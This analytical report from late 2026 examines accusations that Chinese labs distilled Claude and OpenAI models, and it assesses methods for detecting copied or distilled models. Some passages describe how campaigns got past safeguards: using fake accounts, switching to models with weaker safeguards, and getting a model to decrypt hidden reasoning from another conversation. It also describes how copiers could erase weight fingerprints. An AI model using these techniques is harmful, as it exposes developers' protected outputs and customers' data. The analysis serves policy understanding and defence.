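The charge that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is more specific, and Anthropic's account supports it only weakly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 24 July the White House had accused Moonshot of copying it. Moonshot would have had at most six weeks to collect the answers and train on them, which is enough for fine-tuning but not for pre-training. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that Fable was involved in just one distillation case and did not say which. The report's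 section on Moonshot mentions only Opus. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies may have seen evidence that Anthropic left out or that came from another source.

Part of the advisory repeats what companies had already published, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, so that part does not independently confirm their claims. Other parts are new, including the whole case against StepFun. According to SecureWorld, the agencies accuse StepFun of sharing subscriptions among pools of employee accounts.

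The agencies also wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and SecureWorld calls the phrase an inference because the agencies presented no direct evidence for it. The claim is also modest, because Beijing already knew about the allegations by September. American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. There is no public evidence on whether Beijing knew about the campaigns while they were under way.

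### Anthropic's September report

The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The totals are hard to compare directly because they cover such different periods. The last column below assumes that the campaigns Anthropic dates "between May and July" lasted the full three months.

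| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's traffic had grown the most. Its campaign in the February report was the smallest, but by July DeepSeek was sending nearly six times that campaign's total every day. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A busy programming tool could produce as many, so individual accounts would not necessarily have stood out.

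Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the responses to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen models. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model architectures. This second use is not distillation in the ordinary sense, because Claude was helping with engineering work rather than producing responses to train another model on.

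According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, something nobody had alleged before. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts, showed Claude's answers to customers who believed they were using Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but only to collect training data, and did not show customers the answers.

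Anthropic says the requests contained customers' secrets, including live passwords for a Russian government database, internal code from a large Chinese state company, and surveillance footage that it believes a user linked to the Chinese military was analysing. If this is accurate, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed sensitive material from the Chinese state to an American company. That also makes it less likely that Beijing was directing these operations, since a security service would not have approved the transfer.

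Other companies could get Claude's output with few or no queries of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that resell access to Claude and log what their customers write. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. MiniMax may equally have wanted to profit from reselling, which is an active market.

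The totals count exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each company, and not all of them became training examples. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges over a ten-day period to tidy up text it had already collected. It is unclear how many of the relayed requests Moonshot saved.

Anthropic's attributions are nevertheless more convincing in September than in February, because the September report contains details that would be hard to learn from traffic alone. Anthropic writes that Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another lab's model expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. It also describes how DeepSeek chose which customers' requests to forward, and says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. The companies' engineers presumably discussed the work with Claude, and Anthropic could read the conversations.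 Direct statements from the engineers would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published them, perhaps because they would expose customers' data or its detection methods.

Anthropic presents some of its other conclusions as guesses. Xiaomi gave developers a free trial of one of its models, and most of its requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to gather conversations for distillation, but companies give away new products for many reasons.

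### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. It began at a low level on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed the same pattern. That was only about four requests per user, so a limit on volume would not have caught them. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

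The method relied on the encrypted copy of the hidden reasoning that the service gives the customer's software. The software sends this copy back with the next request so that the model can continue where it stopped. The operators took the encrypted text from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out in plain text. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators had not cracked its encryption, broken into a database or directly opened customers' saved conversations. The company has since blocked this method.

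Earlier that month, Anthropic had accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using the same technique. Independent researchers also got it to work on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They ran their tests in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the activity, so some of the earliest requests may have been theirs. That would not explain the jump three weeks later.

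OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot is thinner. It attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for the company and was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical basis for the attribution and declined to elaborate "for security reasons". It also didn't disclose how many users belonged to the cluster or how often the method succeeded. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts partly support each other, since both describe the same company using the same method in the same summer. But American labs share information about such attacks, so one company's suspicion may have influenced the other's.

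### Resellers and mistaken identity

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and most of the alleged campaigns accessed the model through resellers, known as transfer stations. Many ordinary people use them too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

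Resellers mix their customers' requests, which makes it easy to mistake one customer for another. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It had to divide that traffic among the three companies based on the content of the requests rather than account ownership. Anthropic has not said how often it could not tell which company a request came from, or whether it left such exchanges out of its totals.

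The accusations include literal theft. Anthropic says that resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. The victims are the cardholders and the customers, and it is unclear whether the AI developers who bought access from the resellers always knew how they had obtained it.

### No accusation of copied weights

None of these accusers has alleged that a Chinese company copied the weights of an American model. Both of Anthropic's reports describe companies collecting text from Claude. The agencies refer to "tokens" and "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", and explain that Chinese companies reach the models through APIs, cloud providers and resellers, all of which give access to the models' answers. OpenAI explicitly denied a break-in.

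The advisory was meant to warn American AI companies and tell them how to defend themselves. It urges them to take three actions at once: detect suspicious use, alter the answers that suspects receive, and share intelligence about such use. All three are defences against customers. If the agencies had known of a theft of weights, they would have had good reason to recommend protecting weights as well, though they might have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source or given that advice in private.

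### The replies

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and credits the model's gains to its architecture. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot's explanation does not rule out distillation, because a company can invent a better architecture, pre-train the model on its own text and still fine-tune it on Claude's answers.

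The Next Web reported that none of the six companies the agencies named answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September, calling the charges groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had provided no evidence, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times.

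The complaint about evidence is fair, since the agencies published conclusions but not records. The defence of distillation does not address the agencies' objection, because they had called the technique legitimate. They objected to false accounts, disguised traffic and tricks to expose hidden reasoning, and the ministry's reported reply addressed none of these.

Chinese officials were less combative in private. At the July meetings in Chengdu, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no specific commitments. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to The Straits Times. At least some of them probably find the boundary unclear or worry that they have crossed it.

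### Who else distils

Reuters found better evidence than any of the accusers has published, because it comes from the distillers themselves. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times gives three examples:

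- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models.
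- In February 2026, researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to train a smaller model to do the same.

These projects were open and mostly small. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved about 14,000 exchanges for every example the Shanghai team had. Published papers therefore confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but not that they used false accounts or distilled on the scale alleged. The government documents in the review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but none instructs companies to distil American models.

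American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. According to Engadget, OpenAI cited the admission when it withdrew its models from the coding tool Cursor. Musk's testimony makes the case against xAI better documented than the case against any Chinese company, except where the company's own papers describe the practice.

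China's commerce ministry also claimed in July that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation, Chen and Li report. Some of the developers discussed earlier did so. Nvidia fine-tuned its models on answers from DeepSeek's, and the Allen Institute used Alibaba's models to teach Olmo 3. But DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of those models, so nobody needs a false account to run them.

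Nvidia used Kimi K3 to rewrite training answers for its Nemotron 3.5 models, so if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable, the Nemotron models were also trained indirectly on Claude's output.

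## How much distillation adds to a rival model

Counts of exchanges measure how much the accused companies took from American models, but not how much their own models improved. Outsiders can't train the same model with and without the distilled answers, so the estimates vary widely.

The US government has made both a strong claim and a weaker one about distillation. In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Michael Kratsios wrote in his April memorandum that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Both claims could be true, because a company can build its strategy around a method that yields an inferior copy. Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs' advances "depend in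 significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

Researchers who follow the Chinese labs tend to think distillation contributes less. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepted that the February campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months gained. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls distillation "likely only a partial factor", since Chinese labs also publish real innovations.

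Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, argued in Interconnected that a shortage of data explains why only some of them had been caught distilling. China has no equivalent of American data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, and one Chinese team told his group that the local vendors it tried were a waste of money. In his account, independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil to fill the gap, while labs inside large companies such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance can use data from the parent's other businesses.

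Xu wrote this before Anthropic accused Alibaba and Xiaomi. Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's September report, which fits poorly with his explanation. He had allowed that the big companies might distil too, and claimed only that they needed it less. But records of what people buy and watch contain few worked solutions to programming tasks, so a rich parent company may not help a lab much in getting the data that distillers want most.

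### Turning exchanges into tokens

Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic counted in February contained roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Almost all of those tokens were in exchanges with MiniMax and Moonshot. The total is 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, but 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thought it would be very reasonable to make a set like Olmo 3's ten times larger.

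Reuters gave the later total as nearly 200 million exchanges, and the companies' figures add up to about 190 million. On Lambert's assumption, that would be 1.9 trillion to 4.7 trillion tokens, or 13% to 32% of V3's pre-training text. The table also shows the result for 2,000 tokens per exchange, which may be more accurate for much of the traffic.

| Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Number | At 2,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
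|---|---|---|---|---|
| February report, three companies | 16.5 million | 33 billion | 165 billion | 410 billion |
| September report, five companies | 190 million | 380 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Alibaba (September) | 151 million | 300 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot (September) | 23 million | 46 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| DeepSeek (September) | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 120 billion | 300 billion |
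| Z.ai (September) | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| Xiaomi (September) | 0.4 million | 0.8 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |

Lambert's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange suits a hard mathematics problem, where a model may write that much reasoning. It suits a coding tool less well, because the tool makes a new request at every step and sends the earlier steps again each time. If a repair takes 40 steps and the model writes 500 tokens at each, it writes 20,000 tokens in total, but Lambert's assumption would give 400,000. The agencies' phrase, "billions of tokens across millions of interactions" in MeriTalk's paraphrase, would mean thousands of tokens per exchange if taken literally, but it is too vague to settle the question.

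Many exchanges also produced little or no training text, such as those in which Claude only graded an answer. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in the system Z.ai used to clean up Claude's captured reasoning, so the totals could count the same reasoning twice, once when Z.ai collected it and again when Z.ai cleaned it. Developers also throw away much of what they collect.

The counts can also be too low, because they leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed, answers from other companies' models, and transcripts like those that SenseTime bought from data vendors.

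A small collection may be enough anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models came to about 4 billion tokens. Even Xiaomi's campaign would have reached that total at 10,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have come to 3.75 billion tokens at Lambert's upper figure for tokens per exchange. He was probably still right to dismiss them as negligible, because DeepSeek used some of them for grading and for rewriting politically sensitive answers.

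### What a student gains

Epoch AI guessed that distillation could let a company match a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence behind the guess is patchy. Qwen models trained on R1's output scored as well on MATH as ordinary models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only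 about 56% of the time.

In all these cases the developer could see the teacher's full reasoning, either because it owned the teacher or because the teacher's weights were open. A company that distils Claude normally receives only a summary of its reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably too high for a closed teacher, unless the distiller extracts the hidden reasoning, as Anthropic says several did.

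A saving also narrows the gap only if the followers benefit more than the leaders. The leading labs distil their own models too.

Training on a stronger model's plain answers seems to add much less than training on its reasoning. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), an unsigned review of the research, cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion weights trained on a stronger model's answers. Increasing the training data from 25 million tokens to 150 million brought essentially no improvement in knowledge, programming or arithmetic, and the smaller model mainly learned the stronger model's style.

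Distilling reasoning traces produces large gains, but they may not carry over to other kinds of task. The same review cites a 2025 comparison by researchers at Google and Berkeley, in which models trained on examples did up to 79.5% worse on tasks unlike those in their training, while models trained by reinforcement learning improved by 3.5% to 11%. In another study, a model distilled from R1 scored 14.7% lower on medical questions than the Qwen model it started from.

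Anthropic, by contrast, says that in its own research distillation brought significant gains in reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says the student model could also improve in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. A frontier teacher and a large, varied collection of answers might explain the difference, but Anthropic has not published the experiments, so nobody else can check.

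According to the review, distillation mainly saves engineering work. A company with reasoning traces can skip building the system that first taught a model to reason, and a company with records of tool use can postpone building simulated workplaces. The saving shrinks once a company has its own systems and users. Moonshot described its own method for generating tool-use examples in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. Cursor, the American coding-tool company, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on its own users' coding sessions.

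### Checking the dates

A model can't learn from a teacher that does not exist yet, so release dates can rule out some accusations. They can't prove any.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale since June, so its answers could have gone into V3's post-training. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, five weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model with a separate reasoning mode. Claude's reasoning traces therefore played no part in R1 or the original V3.

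OpenAI's models are better candidates. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, although it hid the raw reasoning. That year Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The dates are consistent with distillation, but neither company has shown what the data was or whether DeepSeek trained on it.

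MiniMax has the closest match between its Claude traffic and a model release. According to the unsigned review, the new Claude model that drew MiniMax's traffic was Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February. That left very little time to use Opus 4.6's answers, so M2.5 more likely learned from the older Claude models that MiniMax had already been querying. Some of the later answers may have been meant for MiniMax's next model.

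The White House claims that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable for Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had 37 days to do this, from Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026 to its own preview of K3 on 16 July. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that 15 days could be enough, but that count starts on 1 July. Either period is too short for pre-training.

Moonshot would have had time to fine-tune K3 on Fable's outputs. If it had sent Fable its average of about 250,000 requests a day, at 2,000 tokens per exchange, it could have collected 4 billion tokens in eight days, as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1. One of the Olmo team's runs on 20 billion tokens took about 9,000 chip-hours. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and if it uses the same share of them per token as Kimi K2, the same run on K3 would take about 26,000 chip-hours, or roughly a day on 1,000 chips.

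The dates therefore allow Fable's answers to have improved K3 at the end of its training, but not to have produced most of its ability. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who told reporters he did not think distillation alone could produce so strong a model so soon after Fable. Lambert added that if distillation were enough, everyone could build a K3, and nobody else had. Other researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

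Claude Opus, the model that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, is a more plausible teacher for K3 than Fable. Yet K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, including programming, and trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A student model can sometimes outscore its teacher, but this result suggests that much of K3's ability came from Moonshot's own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

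### The autumn 2026 delays

In the autumn of 2026, American labs made distillation harder, which offers something like a natural experiment. If training on the American models' answers helps rivals a great deal, the companies that lost access to those answers should make slower progress.

Safeguards against distillation have apparently slowed some labs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because these safeguards had become more effective (Reuters, 26 November, in The Business Times). Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot would be unlikely to do that if the models' answers were worthless to it. But if other models can replace Claude and GPT as sources for distillation, the harm from losing them may be temporary, as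 Xu predicted.

The evidence comes from unnamed people, who may find it easier to blame American obstruction than their own company's mistakes. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's previous model, and a training run that large could fall behind for many reasons.

Washington then tightened access to computing power. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. VOA reports that some operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the department will decide case by case.

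The threshold matters far more for pre-training than for later work. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about five months on 750 similar chips. If GLM-5.5 takes four times as much computing as GLM-5, it would need more than three years on the same chips. But the extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3 used only 224 chips for three weeks.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes the same distinction. He told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on overseas computing would do more harm to the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. So far Z.ai's releases don't quite fit this pattern. It released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model, on 23 November, while its flagship was late. Z.ai may have collected the data for GLM-5.4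 before the safeguards tightened.

The new rule makes the delays hard to interpret, although their timing helps a little. Existing customers could mostly keep their computing power until February, so the rule probably does not explain why GLM-5.5 was late in November. It does explain the longer delays that the companies expect. Reuters' source said the computing restrictions could push Z.ai's launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more only if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027. That forecast is evidence about chips and does not measure what distillation adds.

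The rule may already have discouraged new contracts. The Business Times, citing The Information, reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

### The gap with closed models

Estimates of the remaining gap differ. In April 2026 a Stanford report found that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to WYSU (2026). Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer than they are. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind the best closed models on sale.

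Epoch AI found that the lag of open models stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with distillation adding little, since the lag did not shrink as distillation campaigns grew. It is equally consistent with distillation having kept the Chinese labs from falling further behind as American companies bought more chips.

Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. If it does, differences between the Chinese companies may help show why. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. If the computing rule is the main obstacle, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind most. If losing access to American models' answers matters more, Z.ai and DeepSeek should slow down too, though trouble with Huawei's chips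 could have the same effect.

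## Tests of whether one model was copied or distilled from another

Release dates can rule out a teacher, but an examiner has to compare the models to find evidence that one came from another. The possible comparisons depend on the examiner's access. With the weights of both models, the examiner can look for copying. With only the suspect model's weights, the examiner can measure how likely that model is to generate a particular text. With only API access to the suspect model, the examiner has to judge by its answers.

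### Comparing two sets of weights

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before pre-training, so two models trained separately have different weights even if they share a design and learn from the same text. An exact copy is therefore unmistakable. But a copier can train the stolen model further, reorder its internal units or add new parts. To identify a model altered this way, an examiner needs a feature that survives those changes.

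A matching design is weak evidence that one model was copied from another, because developers borrow each other's published designs. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see the number and width of its layers and its vocabulary, and a mismatch in these counts against simple copying.

Researchers have therefore looked for fingerprints in the weights. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI used one to accuse Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's smaller open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claims that Huawei did this by "upcycling", which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

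The fingerprint comes from attention, the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Attention uses four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O. For each table, Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of its weights, a measure of how widely they spread, in every layer from first to last. They then rescaled each sequence of values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the rescaled values for layer $l$ in two models with $L$ layers, the similarity is the correlation

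$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l b_l$$

which is 1 if the two curves have the same shape and near 0 if their shapes are unrelated. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to fit.

Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The fingerprint also persisted in models known to derive from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of a Llama model had almost the same curves as the original, and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from one of its own models still strongly resembled its parent.

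Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July, the day after the paper appeared. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost reported that critics had also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is evidence that Huawei used code Alibaba had released for reuse, but not that it copied Alibaba's weights.

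The two models do resemble each other, and anyone can repeat the calculation because both sets of weights are public. It is much less clear that copying is the only explanation. Correlation compares only the shapes of two curves, and simple shapes match easily. If the spread of the weights in four layers were 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 10, 13, 15 and 19 in another, the correlation would be 0.99. Models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, and the paper attributes such similarity partly to shared training methods. A team that closely followed Alibaba's published design and settings might therefore produce a model with a high correlation. The paper tested too few models to show how often that happens.

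Yoon and colleagues also argue that the fingerprint is robust because it survived the 13 trillion tokens on which Huawei says it trained Pangu. This argument assumes that Pangu was derived from another model, which is what they set out to prove. Apart from the upcycled model, the models they tested with known ancestry had much less additional training.

A copier could also erase the fingerprint without any training. Attention multiplies the results of Q and K, so doubling every weight in Q and halving every weight in K leaves the model's answers unchanged. Using a different scaling factor in each layer would change the curves, because the method's rescaling corrects only for a change that is the same in every layer.

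*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several other fingerprints that compare more than the spread of the weights, including HuRef, AWM and REEF. REEF compares two models' internal states.

### What a closed lab can check in private

Only Anthropic can compare a Chinese model's published weights with Claude's, and it can do so without anyone else's cooperation or knowledge. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the White House had accused the company of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). No American lab has announced a match with its own weights.

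A lab with both files can compare the weights one by one instead of relying on a summary such as their spread. Suppose a thief trains a stolen model further, and the changes are unrelated to the original values. If $r$ is the typical size of the changes divided by the typical size of the original weights, the correlation between the old weights and the new ones is about

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

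Changes half as large as the original weights would leave a correlation of 0.89 with the original, and changes three times as large as the original weights would still leave 0.32. Two unrelated sets of a billion weights would typically have a correlation of about 0.00003, so an obvious trace of the original should remain even after very heavy training.

A thief could make the match harder to find by shuffling the model's internal units, because the lab would first have to work out their original order. Replacing or merging layers would make it harder still. The comparison would not work if the thief released only a student model distilled from the stolen one.

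### Comparing a model with its own earlier version

Distillation does not copy weights, so the examiner has to look for traces of the teacher model's writing in the suspect model. If the suspect's weights are public, the examiner can calculate the probability it assigns to any text. The examiner cannot identify the teacher just by checking which candidate's answers get the highest probability, because some models write more predictable text than others.

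Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, solved this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher they computed

$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss on the teacher's answers and $\ell_R$ is the earlier model's. In an invented example, the suspect has a loss of 0.60 on teacher A's answers and 0.90 on teacher B's, so A looks like the better match. But the earlier model had losses of 0.65 and 1.30. The suspect has improved by only 0.05 on A's answers and by 0.40 on B's, which points to B.

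The team trained small models on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates in every setting, and in one experiment 32 training examples were enough. It also correctly chose DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from R1's output. But when the examiner had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never chose R1. That is a serious problem for an outsider investigating Claude or GPT, who lacks the full reasoning that the labs have.

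Deciding whether a model was distilled at all is harder than picking the most likely teacher from a list. Rawat and colleagues removed a teacher from the list of candidates after calibrating the test on data that included none of that teacher's students. The test then wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on disputed models. R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is consistent with the models' release dates. OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked among the most likely teachers of R1. R1 also had a strong preference for o1's unusual typographical characters. Students the team had trained on o1's answers had the same preference, but it was much weaker.

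Such rankings need careful interpretation. R1 and QwQ ranked as the most likely teachers for OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. The team had no suitable earlier model for comparison, so it used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The team suggests that gpt-oss, R1 and QwQ may all carry traces of o1, and describes its findings on disputed models as preliminary.

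### Distillation as a hypothesis test

A court or regulator cannot learn from a ranking of candidates how often the method would lead to an innocent company being accused. Chen and Du (2026) tried to estimate that rate in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They trained many "shadow" models as stand-ins for the suspect, half on the teacher's reasoning and half only on reference answers to the same questions. The examiner then measures how well each shadow model, and the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning.

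For each question, the test calculates how much better the suspect's result fits the distilled group than the independent group, then adds the evidence over all the questions to get a total $\Lambda$. If there are $M$ independent shadow models, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadow models with } \Lambda \text{ at least as high as the suspect's}}{M + 1}$$

An empirical p-value estimates how often a model trained without the teacher would match the teacher at least as well as the suspect does. With 50 such models for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

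The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects were versions of the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B. At a significance level of 0.02, the test detected every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent ones. A single question separated the two groups by only about 0.6 standard deviations, too little to tell them apart reliably. But if 500 questions gave independent evidence, their total would separate the groups by about 14 standard deviations.

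Chen and Du call the study preliminary. Their examiner knew which questions the suspect model had trained on, and the suspects went through the same training as the shadow models. A real lab has logs of suspicious requests, but it cannot see which answers the distiller kept, and resellers mix many customers' traffic. The lab would also have to train many shadow models similar to the suspect, which would be expensive for a model of Kimi K3's size.

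The independent models are also a weak comparison group because they learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A suspect model trained on a different teacher's reasoning might resemble Qwen more than the independent models do, and so get a low p-value without having been trained on Qwen's output. A fair test would need independent models trained on other teachers' reasoning.

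Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training did not prevent the test from detecting distilled models, although it moved their scores closer to those of models not distilled from the teacher. That experiment had only 20 shadow models in each group, so its lowest possible p-value was about 0.05.

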